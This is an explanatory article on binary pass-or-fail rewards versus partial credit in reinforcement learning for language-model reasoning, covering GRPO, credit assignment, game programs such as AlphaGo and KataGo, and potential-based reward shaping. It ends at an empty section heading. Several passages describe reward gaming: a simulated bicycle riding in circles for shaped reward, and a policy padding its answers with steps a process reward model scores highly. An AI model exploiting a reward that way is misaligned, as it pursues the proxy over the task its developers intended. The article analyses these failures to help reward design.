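# Binary outcome rewards versus partial credit in reasoning training

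## What does a pass-or-fail reward tell a model during training?

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. The system acts, receives a number called a reward, and changes so that well-rewarded behaviour becomes more likely. Since 2024, developers of large language models have relied on reinforcement learning to improve reasoning, the long written working that a model produces before answering a question in mathematics, programming or science. Usually, the model attempts a problem whose answer a program can check, and the reward is 1 if the answer passes and 0 if it does not.

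A pass-or-fail reward gives a model one bit of feedback on a whole solution, which is very little for the amount of work. Zhang (2026), in the survey *From Reasoning to Agentic*, puts a single solution at roughly 500 tokens (words or pieces of words) for school-level problems and at 10,000 to 30,000 or more for hard competition mathematics. Agents that call tools over dozens of turns often use more than 100,000. Several leading projects kept the pass-or-fail reward, though it seems natural to expect a model to learn faster from partial credit, such as the marks a human examiner would give for a sound approach or a correct lemma. Researchers still disagree about when more detailed rewards would work better.

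The model in training is called the *policy*, a rule that gives a probability to each possible next token. One complete attempt, from prompt to final answer, is a *rollout*. An *outcome reward* is given once per rollout, for the final result. A *binary reward* is an outcome reward that is 1 if the result passes the whole check and 0 otherwise. For programs, *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines it as 1 only when the program passes every test. A program that passes 99 tests out of 100 therefore gets a reward of 0, the same as one that does not run.

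### One training step

*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning without first showing it worked solutions. Each training step used 32 questions, and the model wrote a *group* of 16 rollouts for each question, with a limit of 32,768 tokens per rollout that was later raised to 65,536. For mathematics, a rule compared the final answer with the known one; for code, the program was run against a set of test cases. A second rule rewarded the model for putting its reasoning inside the right tags, so the total reward was not strictly one bit. The training algorithm then raised the probability of the rollouts that had done better than their group and lowered the probability of the others. Over 10,400 steps, accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

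The formula that turns rewards into changes in the network is the policy gradient. Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *VinePPO*, write it like this:

∇J = E [ Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) · A(sₜ, aₜ) ]

J is the average reward, which training is meant to increase. The text so far is sₜ, the next token is aₜ, and π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability that the policy gave to that token. ∇ log π is the direction in which to move the network's parameters to make the token more likely. A is the *advantage*, a measure of how much better the choice did than expected. A positive advantage moves the parameters along ∇ log π, a negative one moves them the opposite way, and a larger advantage in either direction moves them further. E denotes an average over many rollouts. Much of the dispute about partial credit is over which number to use for A.

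DeepSeek used an algorithm called group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which computes the advantage of rollout i from the rewards r in its group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of r) / (standard deviation of r)

Suppose 2 of 16 rollouts succeed. The mean reward is 2/16 = 0.125, and the standard deviation is √(0.125 × 0.875), about 0.331. Each success gets (1 − 0.125)/0.331, or about +2.65, and each failure gets (0 − 0.125)/0.331, or about −0.38. The 16 values add up to zero. GRPO assigns each rollout's value to every token in it. If a successful solution contains a 3,000-token dead end before the right method, each token in the dead end also gets +2.65.

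The mean that GRPO subtracts is an example of a *baseline*, the expected reward that a training algorithm subtracts from the actual reward to reduce noise. Without it, a problem that the policy nearly always solves would produce many large positive updates with hardly any information in them. Subtracting a baseline doesn't change the average direction of the update as long as the baseline doesn't depend on the rollout it is applied to. Li and colleagues make this point about a close relative of GRPO that compares each rollout with the average of the *other* rollouts in the group. GRPO's mean also includes the rollout itself. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) shows that this only scales the difference between the reward and the baseline by a constant factor, 15/16 for a group of 16, which a slightly larger learning rate offsets.

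Dividing by the standard deviation is less neutral, because it influences what the policy learns first even when the reward is binary. For binary rewards, Bay and Yearick prove that the update from one group equals the standard deviation multiplied by the difference between the average direction that favours the successes and the average direction that favours the failures. With k successes among G rollouts, the standard deviation is √(k(G − k))/G, or 0.33 for 2 out of 16 and 0.5 for an even split. Dr. GRPO, a variant that omits the division, multiplies the same difference by the square of the standard deviation, or 0.11 and 0.25 in these cases. Compared with Dr. GRPO, GRPO therefore gives relatively more weight to problems that the policy almost always fails or almost always solves. In the limit of large groups, GRPO weights a small gain on a problem with a 5% success rate more than twice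 as heavily as the same gain on a problem with a 50% success rate.

A model can learn which tokens help from a single reward spread over thousands of them because the signal is averaged over many rollouts. Suppose a policy solves a problem half the time, and half its rollouts include a habit such as substituting the answer back into the equation. Rollouts with the habit succeed 60% of the time and rollouts without it 40%. Before the division, tokens that belong to the habit receive an average advantage of +0.1, while text that occurs equally often in successful and failed rollouts averages zero. But each rollout contributes either +0.5 or −0.5, so it takes about 25 rollouts with the habit before the average is even one standard error above zero.

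### When one bit is no information at all

Consider a group in which every rollout fails. Each reward equals the mean, each advantage is zero, and the policy does not change. The same happens when every rollout passes. If the policy solves a problem with probability p and its attempts are independent, all G rollouts pass with probability p^G and all of them fail with probability (1 − p)^G. The chance of a group with something to compare is therefore

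1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

| Chance of solving the problem (p) | Useful groups, G = 8 | Useful groups, G = 16 | Useful groups, G = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| 0.1 | 57% | 81% | nearly 100% |
| 0.05 | 34% | 56% | 96% |
| 0.01 | 8% | 15% | 47% |
| 0.001 | 0.8% | 1.6% | 6% |

If each rollout succeeds with probability p = 0.001 and each group has G = 16 rollouts, about one group in 63 produces an update, so each update takes roughly a thousand rollouts. At 10,000 tokens per rollout, that is ten million tokens. Larger groups don't reduce this total, because the chance that a group produces an update rises roughly in proportion to its size.

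Groups whose attempts all earn the same reward, and so produce no update, are common. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with recorded success rates for Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small open model that had tried each problem 64 times. They found that 44% of groups would produce no update at G = 8, 32% at G = 16 and 17% at G = 64. They call 11.2% of the problems irreducible, because the model solved them in all 64 attempts (7.2%) or in none (4.0%). That label is a little strong, since a model that solves a problem once in a hundred tries has a better than even chance of failing all 64. A real training run produced a figure similar to the 44% calculated for G = 8. In *ThinkPrior*, Sha, Zhai and Zhao (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model with groups of eight on randomly chosen problems, and 38% of the groups in the first ten steps had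 identical rewards.

Many of the uniform groups, in which every attempt gets the same reward, come from easy problems, and their share grows as the policy improves. These problems waste computing time but do little other harm, because the policy has already learned to solve them. Problems on which every attempt fails are a more serious loss, because the policy still needs to learn them. Developers can discard uniform groups and draw replacements, but this doesn't help the policy learn a problem it never solves.

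*LoRA Without Regret*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, estimates that a policy gradient gets roughly one bit of information per rollout, however long the rollout is, while learning from worked text yields an amount that grows with the number of tokens. One bit is the most a binary reward can carry, and a result that was nearly certain beforehand carries less, about 0.08 bits on average when p = 0.01 and 0.01 bits when p = 0.001. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, trained on some 5.3 million rollouts, therefore absorbed at most about 5.3 million bits by this count. Thinking Machines predicted that a very small set of adjustable parameters should be enough for this kind of training. In its experiments on mathematics problems, training a small add-on to the network worked as well as retraining every parameter.

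Counting bits can mislead, though. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) argues that the bits from ordinary text mostly concern predicting the next word, which nobody wants for its own sake, while the bit from a rollout concerns exactly what the developers care about. This seems to explain why so few bits go so far, but each bit still takes a lot of compute to obtain, and the argument holds only if the checker is correct. *Luck Is Not Skill* (2026) calculates the effect of a checker that misjudges 2% of rollouts at random. A group of eight correct rollouts, which should produce no update, then looks mixed 15% of the time. If the checker wrongly fails one of the eight, that rollout receives an advantage of −2.47 and the other seven receive +0.35 each, which moves the policy away from a correct solution.

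### Value, advantage and credit assignment

Even a correct verdict applies to the whole rollout. Working out which steps caused the success or failure is the problem of *credit assignment*. The standard tool for this is the *value function*, the expected final reward from a given point onward. With a binary reward, this is the probability of success from that point. It depends on the policy as well as the text, so the same half-finished proof may have a value of 0.9 for a strong model and 0.2 for a weak one.

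Take a solution in three steps. Before the policy writes anything, its chance of solving the problem is 0.4. It opens with a poor substitution, after which the chance is 0.1. In the next step it notices the mistake and finds a better route, which lifts the chance to 0.6. The last step reaches the correct answer, so the value ends at 1. The advantage of a step is the value after it minus the value before it:

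- poor substitution: 0.1 − 0.4 = −0.3
- recovery: 0.6 − 0.1 = +0.5
- correct finish: 1 − 0.6 = +0.4

The three numbers sum to 0.6 because the values in the middle cancel, leaving the final reward minus the starting value, 1 − 0.4. For this problem, the value function divides a fixed total among the steps of a solution, +0.6 if the solution succeeds and −0.4 if it fails.

GRPO uses only the total reward. If the group's mean reward is 0.4, every token in this solution gets +0.6 before the division and about +1.22 after it, so the update wrongly reinforces the poor substitution. Averaged over many rollouts, the outcome reward gives the step the right credit. Of ten rollouts that open with the same substitution, on average one succeeds and gets +0.6 while nine fail and get −0.4 each, for an average of −0.3. An accurate value function would supply the right credit from the first rollout. In practice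 a policy seldom writes the same opening twice, so the averaging has to happen across similar openings.

In real solutions, the chance of success changes less from step to step than in this example. Kazemnejad and colleagues measured it before and after each step in solutions to MATH, a standard set of competition problems, and found that most steps hardly changed it. In one solution they show, a single step decides the outcome, and the policy always finishes correctly after it. If that is typical, most of GRPO's pushes apply to text that made little or no difference. Zhang calls the method a crude approximation that works for shorter rollouts, and gives the example of an agent that makes one wrong tool call on its third turn, followed by dozens of correct actions that receive the same penalty as the mistake.

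In practice, the values 0.4, 0.1 and 0.6 are unknown and have to be estimated. One way is to restart the policy many times from each point and count the successes, as Kazemnejad and colleagues do, but this requires many extra rollouts. The older way is to train a second network, a *critic*, to estimate the value function while the policy learns. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm that GRPO simplifies, normally uses a critic, and Go programs that learn only from wins and losses depend on a similar network. GRPO has no critic. It uses the group's mean reward to estimate the value at the start of the problem and makes no estimate for any later point.

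### Three things called partial credit

People use "partial credit" for three different changes to the pass-or-fail reward, and arguments about it are often confused because people mean different ones. A useful test is whether the policy that gets the most reward under the new scheme is also the one that most often gets the whole answer right.

Grading the final result by degree changes the goal of training. The common version for code is the *pass-rate reward*, an outcome reward equal to the fraction of a program's tests that pass. Suppose one policy's programs always pass nine tests out of ten, while another's pass all ten half the time and none otherwise. Their average pass-rate rewards are 0.9 and 0.5, but their average binary rewards are 0 and 0.5, so the two rewards favor different policies. Grading by degree may still be worthwhile, because when every program in a group fails, their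 rewards can now differ and give the model something to learn from. Experiments are needed to determine whether this produces better programs.

Whether scoring individual steps changes the goal of training depends on what the scores measure and how the trainer uses them. A *process reward model* (PRM) is a learned model that scores each step of reasoning. If it scores steps for being correct and relevant, adding those scores to the reward changes the goal, because the policy can get more reward by writing more steps that score well, whether or not they lead to the answer. In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) argue for scoring each step by how much it changes the chance of eventual success. They also observe that if this chance is the policy's own, adding the scores doesn't change the direction of the update, because the policy gradient from the outcome reward already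 contains the same quantity. They therefore use the success rate of a *different* model, which can separate good steps from bad ones even where the policy would fail after either. This does change the updates, and is meant to help find correct answers sooner.

Estimating values, with a critic or with extra rollouts, doesn't change the training goal. The policy still receives 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else, and the estimates only help divide that result among the steps with less noise. Zhang's survey draws a similar main distinction, between methods that redistribute credit for an outcome and those that add another signal, such as reward shaping. Errors in the estimates can still distort training, however. An error in the value before a step adds noise but cancels on average, as with a badly chosen baseline, while an error in the value after the step does not cancel.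 Suppose the chance of success is 0.4 before the poor substitution and 0.1 after it, but a critic estimates the second value at 0.7. The step then receives +0.3 instead of −0.3, and training favours the substitution for as long as the critic makes that mistake.

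## How do game-playing programs learn good moves from wins and losses alone?

Developers of game-playing programs faced the credit assignment problem decades before anyone used reinforcement learning to improve a language model's reasoning. A game of backgammon or Go yields one result after dozens or hundreds of moves, and the result doesn't show which moves decided it. The programs described here all learned a value function from final results, but they differed in how they trained it and how they used its estimates to improve play.

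### Backgammon: learning from the next position

*Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) describes a small neural network that learned backgammon by playing against itself. The network estimated the expected outcome from any board position. To choose a move, the program scored every position it could reach with its dice roll and moved to the best one. It had no separate policy network because good estimates of the outcome were enough to pick moves.

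Temporal-difference learning, the "TD" in the name, adjusts each estimate towards the estimate one move later. It relies on the Bellman equation, which every correct value function satisfies. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues, 2026) derives its general form: the value of a situation equals the expected immediate reward plus the expected value of the next situation, usually with a discount on later rewards. Backgammon gives no reward until the game ends, so the value of a position must equal the average value of the positions that can follow it. If a program rates a position at 0.7 and the positions after it average 0.5, at least one estimate is wrong, and the program can start correcting it before the game is over.

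After each move, TD-Gammon changed the weights of its network by

α (Yₜ₊₁ − Yₜ) · Σₖ λᵗ⁻ᵏ ∇Yₖ, with k running from 1 to t

Y is the network's estimate, so Yₜ₊₁ − Yₜ is the value after a move minus the value before it. The earlier three-step example used the same difference to calculate each step's advantage. The constant α sets the size of the correction, and ∇Yₖ gives the direction of weight change that raises the estimate for position k. After the last move, the actual result z replaces Yₜ₊₁.

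The number λ, between 0 and 1, determines how strongly a surprise changes the estimates for earlier positions. Suppose a program wins a game with only three positions, each rated 0.5 in a simple table, with α = 0.1 and a win worth 1. The three estimates are equal, so the only surprise comes at the end, when the result exceeds the last estimate by 0.5. With λ = 0, only the last position's estimate changes, to 0.55. If the program wins again along the same path, the middle estimate rises to 0.505, but the first doesn't change until a third such game. With λ = 1, all three rise to 0.55 after the first game. With λ = 0.7, they rise to 0.5245, 0.535 and 0.55, in order of play.

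Using later estimates in place of the reward received is called *bootstrapping*. A low λ means heavy bootstrapping, which reduces the effect of later dice rolls on an early position's estimate but also copies any errors from later estimates into it. With λ = 1, the successive differences add up to the final result minus the position's estimate, so the estimate is corrected toward the final result alone.

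Tesauro started TD-Gammon's network from random weights. Its first games lasted hundreds or thousands of moves, compared with 50 or 60 in normal play. Within a few thousand games it had learned elementary tactics such as hitting the opponent's exposed pieces, and it learned subtler ideas after tens of thousands. After 200,000 games, a network that saw only the raw board played about as well as Neurogammon, Tesauro's earlier program, which had learned from expert games. Adding Neurogammon's handcrafted descriptions of the position to the input made TD-Gammon much stronger. A later version lost a 40-game session against Bill Robertie, a former world champion, by one point.

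The value network behind these results commonly misjudged positions by a tenth of a point or more, while master-level choices often depend on smaller differences. Tesauro's explanation is that the positions a player chooses between are much alike, so the network misjudges them all by about the same amount and still ranks them correctly.

Tesauro also thought backgammon was unusually well suited to this kind of learning. The dice lead the program into varied positions, bring even randomly played games to an end, and make the chance of winning change smoothly from one position to the next. He expected chess and Go, which have no dice, to be harder.

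### The first AlphaGo and the games it memorized

*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) describes AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that used a combination of methods to beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015. Its policy network first learned to predict the moves of strong human players. It then improved through a policy gradient method by playing against earlier versions of itself, with a reward of +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 at every step before the end of the game.

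The first version of this second stage assigned credit as crudely as GRPO does, giving +1 to every move in a won game, including blunders. After a day of training on 1.28 million games, the new network still beat the old one more than 80% of the time. Without looking ahead, it also won 85% of its games against Pachi, then the strongest open-source Go program. Repeating the stage with a learned value function as the baseline brought only a small further improvement.

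The value function was a second network, which learned to predict the winner from a single position. Silver and colleagues first trained it on complete human games, but it overfitted, memorizing their results instead of learning to judge new positions. The human collection held 29.4 million positions from only 160,000 games, so each result served as the label for about 180 positions. Because successive positions in a game differ by one stone and share the same result, a network could lower its error by recognizing the game.

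The solution was to have the program play more than 30 million new games against itself and train on one position from each. To vary the positions, the program picked a random point in each game, played up to it with the network trained on human games, made one random legal move, and let the stronger network finish. It then added the position right after the random move to the training set, labeled with the game's final result.

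| Training data | Positions | Separate results | Error on training data | Error on test data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human games, many positions from each | 29.4 million | 160,000 | 0.19 | 0.37 |
| Self-play, one position per game | 30 million | 30 million | 0.226 | 0.234 |

The errors are mean squared differences between prediction and result. Because the kind of game changed along with the sampling, the gap between training and test error is better evidence than the level of either, and it shrank from 0.18 to 0.008. The number of positions hardly changed, but the number of independent results, each carrying at most one bit, grew from 160,000 to 30 million. This required playing a whole game for every example.

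### AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero

In 2017 DeepMind replaced this pipeline with a simpler one that used no human games. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues trained AlphaGo Zero, starting from random play, with a single network, (p, v) = f(s). Given a position s, the network produced p, a probability for every move, and v, an estimate of the result for the player about to move, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win.

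Before each move, the program explored possible continuations with Monte Carlo tree search. It ran 1,600 simulations, each of which started from the current position and followed moves down a growing tree. At every position already in the tree, the simulation took the move with the highest value of

Q + k · P · √(ΣN) / (1 + N)

Q is the average value that earlier simulations found after the move, P is the network's probability for the move, N is the number of simulations that have tried it, and ΣN is the sum of N over all the moves. The constant k controls how widely the search explores. When a simulation reached a new position, the program used the network to evaluate it once instead of playing the game out, then included the result in the average for every move on the path.

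Suppose that after 100 simulations, with k = 1, move A has P = 0.6, N = 80 and Q = 0.10, while move B has P = 0.1, N = 4 and Q = 0.30. A scores 0.10 + 0.6 × 10/81, or about 0.17, and B scores 0.30 + 0.1 × 10/5, or 0.50, so the next simulation tries B. If B's Q stays high, B gets most of the later visits, even though the network initially gave it one-sixth of A's probability. If further simulations find a reply that refutes B, its Q falls and the search returns to A.

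The shares of visits form a second set of move probabilities, π, which usually favour much stronger moves than p. The program chose its moves from π, at random in proportion to the visits for the first 30 moves and then always the most visited one. At the end of the game, it stored each position together with its π and with z, the result from the viewpoint of the player who was about to move. Training then reduced this loss:

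l = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term pulls the value towards the final result. A single result is a poor guide to a position's value, but the errors average out over many games. If players win from similar positions 60% of the time, the v with the smallest average error is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−1) = 0.2, which is the expected result. The second term pulls the network's move probabilities towards those of the search. The third discourages large weights θ, to limit overfitting.

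The final result therefore affects p only indirectly. It trains v, the search uses v to compare moves, and p learns from the comparison. A good move in a lost game still becomes more probable if the search visited it often. The program turns one bit per game into a detailed training target for every move, provided that v is informative enough to guide the search. At first v is random, but simulations near the end of a game reach finished positions, which the rules score exactly. Better estimates can then spread back to earlier positions.

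The loop then repeated with the improved network. A new version had to win more than 55% of 400 test games against the current best before it could generate the next training games. After three days and 4.9 million training games, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. A larger network trained for 40 days reached an Elo rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it. A 200-point lead on this scale means a 75% chance of winning. Search therefore provided much of the program's playing strength as well as its training targets.

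AlphaGo Zero went back to taking many positions from the same game. Over the three-day run, it used each result about 290 times, which could have caused overfitting again. When Silver and colleagues trained the same kind of network on human games for comparison, they avoided overfitting by having it predict moves and results together and giving the value error a weight of only 0.01. The self-play run weighted the move and value errors equally, but it drew positions from the latest 500,000 games and kept adding new ones, so the network probably had little time to memorize any of them.

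AlphaZero extended the method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess). In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) kept the loss function but set z to 0 for a draw, so that v estimated the expected result instead of the chance of winning. They also dropped the 55% test and updated a single network continuously. AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a leading chess program, after four hours of training, and the finished version lost none of 100 games against it. AlphaZero learned from only the rules and the results of its games, while Stockfish judged positions with features and weights that people had designed and tuned, such as the worth of each piece. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) credits AlphaZero as the first program to be both general and strong.

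During those few hours, 5,000 specialized chips generated the games whose results the networks learned from, and only 64 trained the networks. DeepSeek later tried AlphaGo's method on language models and encountered difficulties that don't arise in Go.

### An opponent of equal strength

Self-play has an advantage that a fixed set of problems lacks: it keeps the outcome uncertain. The average information in a pass-or-fail result, in bits, is

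H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

where p is the chance of success. It reaches its maximum of 1 bit at p = 0.5 and has already fallen to 0.47 bits at p = 0.1. A beginner who plays only against a champion loses every game and learns almost nothing from the results. A program that plays against itself has an opponent exactly as strong as it is, so each side wins about half the time, whether the program is a few minutes old or better than any human. In Go, the second player gets compensation points called *komi*, typically 7.5, which offset the advantage of moving first and rule out draws.

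A game of Go always has a winner and a loser, so self-play also avoids the groups of identical rewards that give GRPO no training signal. Mathematics problems, unlike a self-play opponent, do not get harder as the model improves, so developers have to find new ones that it solves some of the time.

Even at the best success rate for learning, getting one bit of information from an outcome can take a lot of computation. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* puts that rate at 50%, and estimates that a language model attempting tasks at that level could need more than a million tokens per attempt. A typical game of Go lasts only about 150 moves, but at 1,600 simulations per move, AlphaGo Zero evaluated positions up to 240,000 times to finish such a game. It helped that the program also used these evaluations to improve its choice of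 moves.

Lopsided positions also cause trouble during play. Baudiš (2011) observed that tree search in Go chooses moves badly when one side is far ahead or behind, because the signal is weak compared with the noise. If 98% of simulated games end in a win whatever the next move is, the few losses are little help in telling a good move from a poor one. Programmers responded with dynamic komi, which gives one side imaginary points during the search so that the simulated games split more evenly between wins and losses.

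Self-play gives a program an equal opponent, but it doesn't guarantee useful experience. Tesauro warned that in a game without dice, a program might explore only a narrow range of positions and settle on a terrible strategy that happens to work against itself. For a similar reason, AlphaGo trained against randomly chosen earlier versions of its policy. AlphaGo Zero chose its opening moves partly at random and added random noise to its move probabilities at the start of each search.

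### Winning by half a point

The margin of victory is an obvious form of partial credit in Go. Each player's score is the number of points on the board they occupy or surround, so a program could try to maximize its margin instead of its chance of winning. The rewards for AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero depended only on who won, so a win by half a point counted as much as a win by fifty.

A program that maximizes its average margin of victory can win fewer games than one that maximizes its chance of winning. Suppose move A leads to a half-point win 90% of the time and a half-point loss otherwise, for an average margin of +0.4. Move B leads to a win by 40.5 points 30% of the time and a loss by 10.5 points otherwise, for an average of 0.3 × 40.5 − 0.7 × 10.5 = +4.8. A program that maximizes the margin picks B and loses 70% of its games. This problem can affect tree search because it averages values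 over many continuations, so a few enormous wins can outweigh many narrow losses. Rewarding the margin changes the goal in the same way as rewarding the fraction of tests passed.

Ignoring the margin of victory also has drawbacks. A program that is almost certain to win rates a move that wins by one point as highly as one that wins by ten, so it gives up points in the endgame. In handicap games, where one player starts with extra stones, nearly every move may have the same chance of winning, and the program plays weak moves. People who study its moves in such positions get poor advice.

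A reward can safely distinguish more than wins and losses if the game's scoring does too, as in backgammon. A player who wins before the opponent has removed any pieces scores a *gammon*, worth twice as much as an ordinary win. TD-Gammon estimated the chances of four outcomes, an ordinary win or a gammon for either side, and chose moves to maximize its expected points. This reward matched the task because backgammon players compete for points.

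### KataGo's extra targets

*Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) introduced KataGo, a program that followed the AlphaZero method with a fraction of the computation. Wu thought the value function was a bottleneck because it had "only one noisy binary result per entire game" to learn from. Improving it required more games, but improving the move probabilities required deeper searches, which left time for fewer games. KataGo therefore ran a full search on a quarter of its turns and a much faster one on the rest, and recorded only the fully searched turns for training. Without this change, a run took about 1.37 times as long to reach the same strength.

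The larger gain came from asking the network to predict more. Besides the winner, KataGo's network predicted the final score and the final owner of every point on the board. The loss for ownership was

−wₒ Σ o log ô

summed over all board points and both players, where o records who finally owned the point, ô is the network's prediction, and wₒ is a weight that shrinks as the board grows. A full-size board has 361 points, so each finished game supplied 361 ownership labels where AlphaZero had one result. Two further terms compared the predicted distribution of scores with the actual score: one rewarded an exact guess, and the other penalized predictions according to how far they were from it. To obtain these labels, KataGo played its games to the end, whereas AlphaGo Zero usually resigned once a game was clearly lost.

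The network was trained to predict these targets, such as who will own a corner, but it was not rewarded for achieving them. The extra terms help it learn to recognize a good result without changing what counts as one. Wu gives the example of a game lost mainly because the network misjudged one region. The result alone doesn't show which region it misjudged, so the correction spreads over the whole board. The ownership labels show large errors in that region and small ones elsewhere, so the network needs fewer games to fix its judgment.

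Wu tested the idea with an ablation, removing one component at a time in training runs of about two days each. Full KataGo reached an Elo rating of 1329, and the version without ownership and score targets reached 1139, a gap that corresponds to winning about three games in four. The full program reached the weaker version's level 1.65 times as fast. That was the largest speedup among the six components tested, slightly ahead of a change to the network's architecture at 1.60. The benefit lasted to the end of the runs, when the network was already near professional strength. Wu removed ownership and score together, so the experiment can't separate their contributions. The speedup factors are approximate.

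From this result, Wu proposes the general rule that learning to predict smaller events is likely to help when the outcome is their sum or depends on all or any of them happening. One such outcome is a verdict that requires every test to pass. Researchers have since trained critics for language models, giving the critics test results as input.

KataGo did give the score some weight in its goal too, mainly to make the program more useful for analysing human games and for handicap play. Its search maximized

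(+1 for a win or −1 for a loss) + c · (2/π) · arctan((x − x₀)/b)

where x is the final margin, x₀ is the average margin the network predicted at the start of the search, and b is the width of the board. Wu set c to 0.5 and lowered it to 0.4 after two days. The arctangent flattens out, so with c = 0.4 the score term always stays between −0.4 and +0.4. No margin, however large, could make a certain loss look better than a certain win, and the search had little reason to gamble on a huge one.

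With this weight, an extra ten points on a full-size board added at most about 0.12 to the total, as much as a six-percentage-point increase in the chance of winning. KataGo could therefore accept a slightly riskier move for a better score. Wu argued that the weight gave the program something to learn in positions where the winner was no longer in doubt, but did not run an ablation on it alone, so its effect on playing strength is unknown.

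## When does partial credit change what the model learns to do?

Wu capped KataGo's score bonus, but developers who add partial credit often set no such limit, and the system may then pursue the partial credit instead of the goal. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained a program to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the program for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away. It learned to ride in circles around the starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, because it earned a reward for part of each lap and was not punished for the rest.

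*Reward shaping* means adding rewards to guide a learner. Klassen's lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016) reduce the bicycle's problem to a track of four positions with the goal just past the last one. Each move along the track earns −1, and the move into the goal earns 100, so riding straight there earns −3 + 100 = 97. Adding 3 for every forward move along the track raises this total to 106, but a move forward and a move back then earn 2 − 1 = 1 together. Shuttling back and forth for 1,000 moves earns 500, so the rider can earn more by continuing than by finishing.

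Subtracting the bonus of 3 on every backward move fixes this. A forward move then earns +2 and a backward move −4, so the pair totals −2, the same as without the bonus.

### Why the added rewards cancel

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved a general version of this remedy. Give every state s a number Φ(s), its *potential*, and add the following to the reward for moving from s to the next state s′:

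F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards, and γ = 1 means no discount. The theorem is that, for any function Φ of the state, the best policy with the added reward is also the best policy without it. On the track, the values of Φ are 0, 3, 6 and 9.

With γ = 1 the proof takes a few lines. Suppose a rollout passes through the states s₀, s₁, …, sₙ and earns a total of U from the original reward. The added rewards sum to

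(Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + (Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + … + (Φ(sₙ) − Φ(sₙ₋₁)) = Φ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

because every potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The rollout's new total is U + Φ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀). The starting potential Φ(s₀) is the same whatever the policy does. The final potential Φ(sₙ) depends on where the rollout ends, so the proof needs a condition: Φ must be zero at every final state. Each total is then U − Φ(s₀), and the average reward of every policy shifts by the same amount. This preserves the ranking of all policies, including the mediocre ones.

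Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, shows what happens without that condition. A learner can end a task in a state worth 0, with a potential of 1,000, or in one worth 100, with a potential of 10. If the previous state has a potential of zero and γ = 1, the shaped rewards are 1,000 and 110, so the learner prefers the worthless ending. Grześ had earlier suggested dropping the added reward on the last move, but the same imbalance can then arise one state earlier. Setting the final potential to zero works because the last move then subtracts whatever potential the learner has built up. On the track, a potential of 9 at the goal is harmless because the goal is the only possible ending, so the total for every route to it rises by 9.

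Ng and colleagues also proved that an added reward that isn't potential-based can make a worse policy score best, unless the designer knows something more about the task. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) points out that giving a milestone bonus only once prevents repeated collection but can still change which rollouts training favors. Suppose a trainer gives 0.5 for stating a useful lemma and 1 for a correct final answer. A policy that always states the lemma and solves 40% of problems averages 0.9, while one that never states it and solves 60% averages 0.6. A potential-based scheme would subtract the 0.5 at the end of the rollout, whether or not the answer was right, and the averages would return to 0.4 and 0.6.

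### Shaping a language model's reward

A language model's state is the text so far. Because this text only grows, the model can't return to an earlier state as the bicycle did, but it can keep writing steps that earn rewards.

Potential-based shaping has no effect under ordinary GRPO. All rollouts in a group start from the same prompt, so shaping lowers each total by the same Φ(s₀), and subtracting the group's mean removes the difference. A group in which every attempt fails still produces no update. Shaping can affect the updates only if the trainer gives different tokens different credit, for instance by crediting each token with the rewards that come after it. The potentials from that point on cancel as before, and a token chosen in state sₜ receives U − Φ(sₜ), where U is the outcome reward and Φ(sₜ) acts as a baseline. If Φ is the policy's own chance of success, shaping does the same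 job as a critic.

The guarantee that a potential-based bonus leaves the best policy unchanged requires the potential to be zero at final states, a condition that is easy to miss. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning*, trained a model to score the quality of reasoning and gave correct solutions a bonus that rose with the score. They present this bonus as potential-based and offer a proof that it leaves the best policy unchanged. But in their derivation, the sum left after cancellation is the score of the finished solution, so the final potential is not zero. Suppose half the reward for a correct answer depends on the score. A policy that is always right, with a score of 0.2, averages 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6. A policy that is right 90% of the time, with a score of 0.9, averages 0.9 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.855, so the bonus favors the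 less accurate policy. Training with the bonus may still be useful, and Zhang and colleagues report gains of up to 3.9%, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that the best policy stays the same.

### Why a pass-rate reward is a different goal

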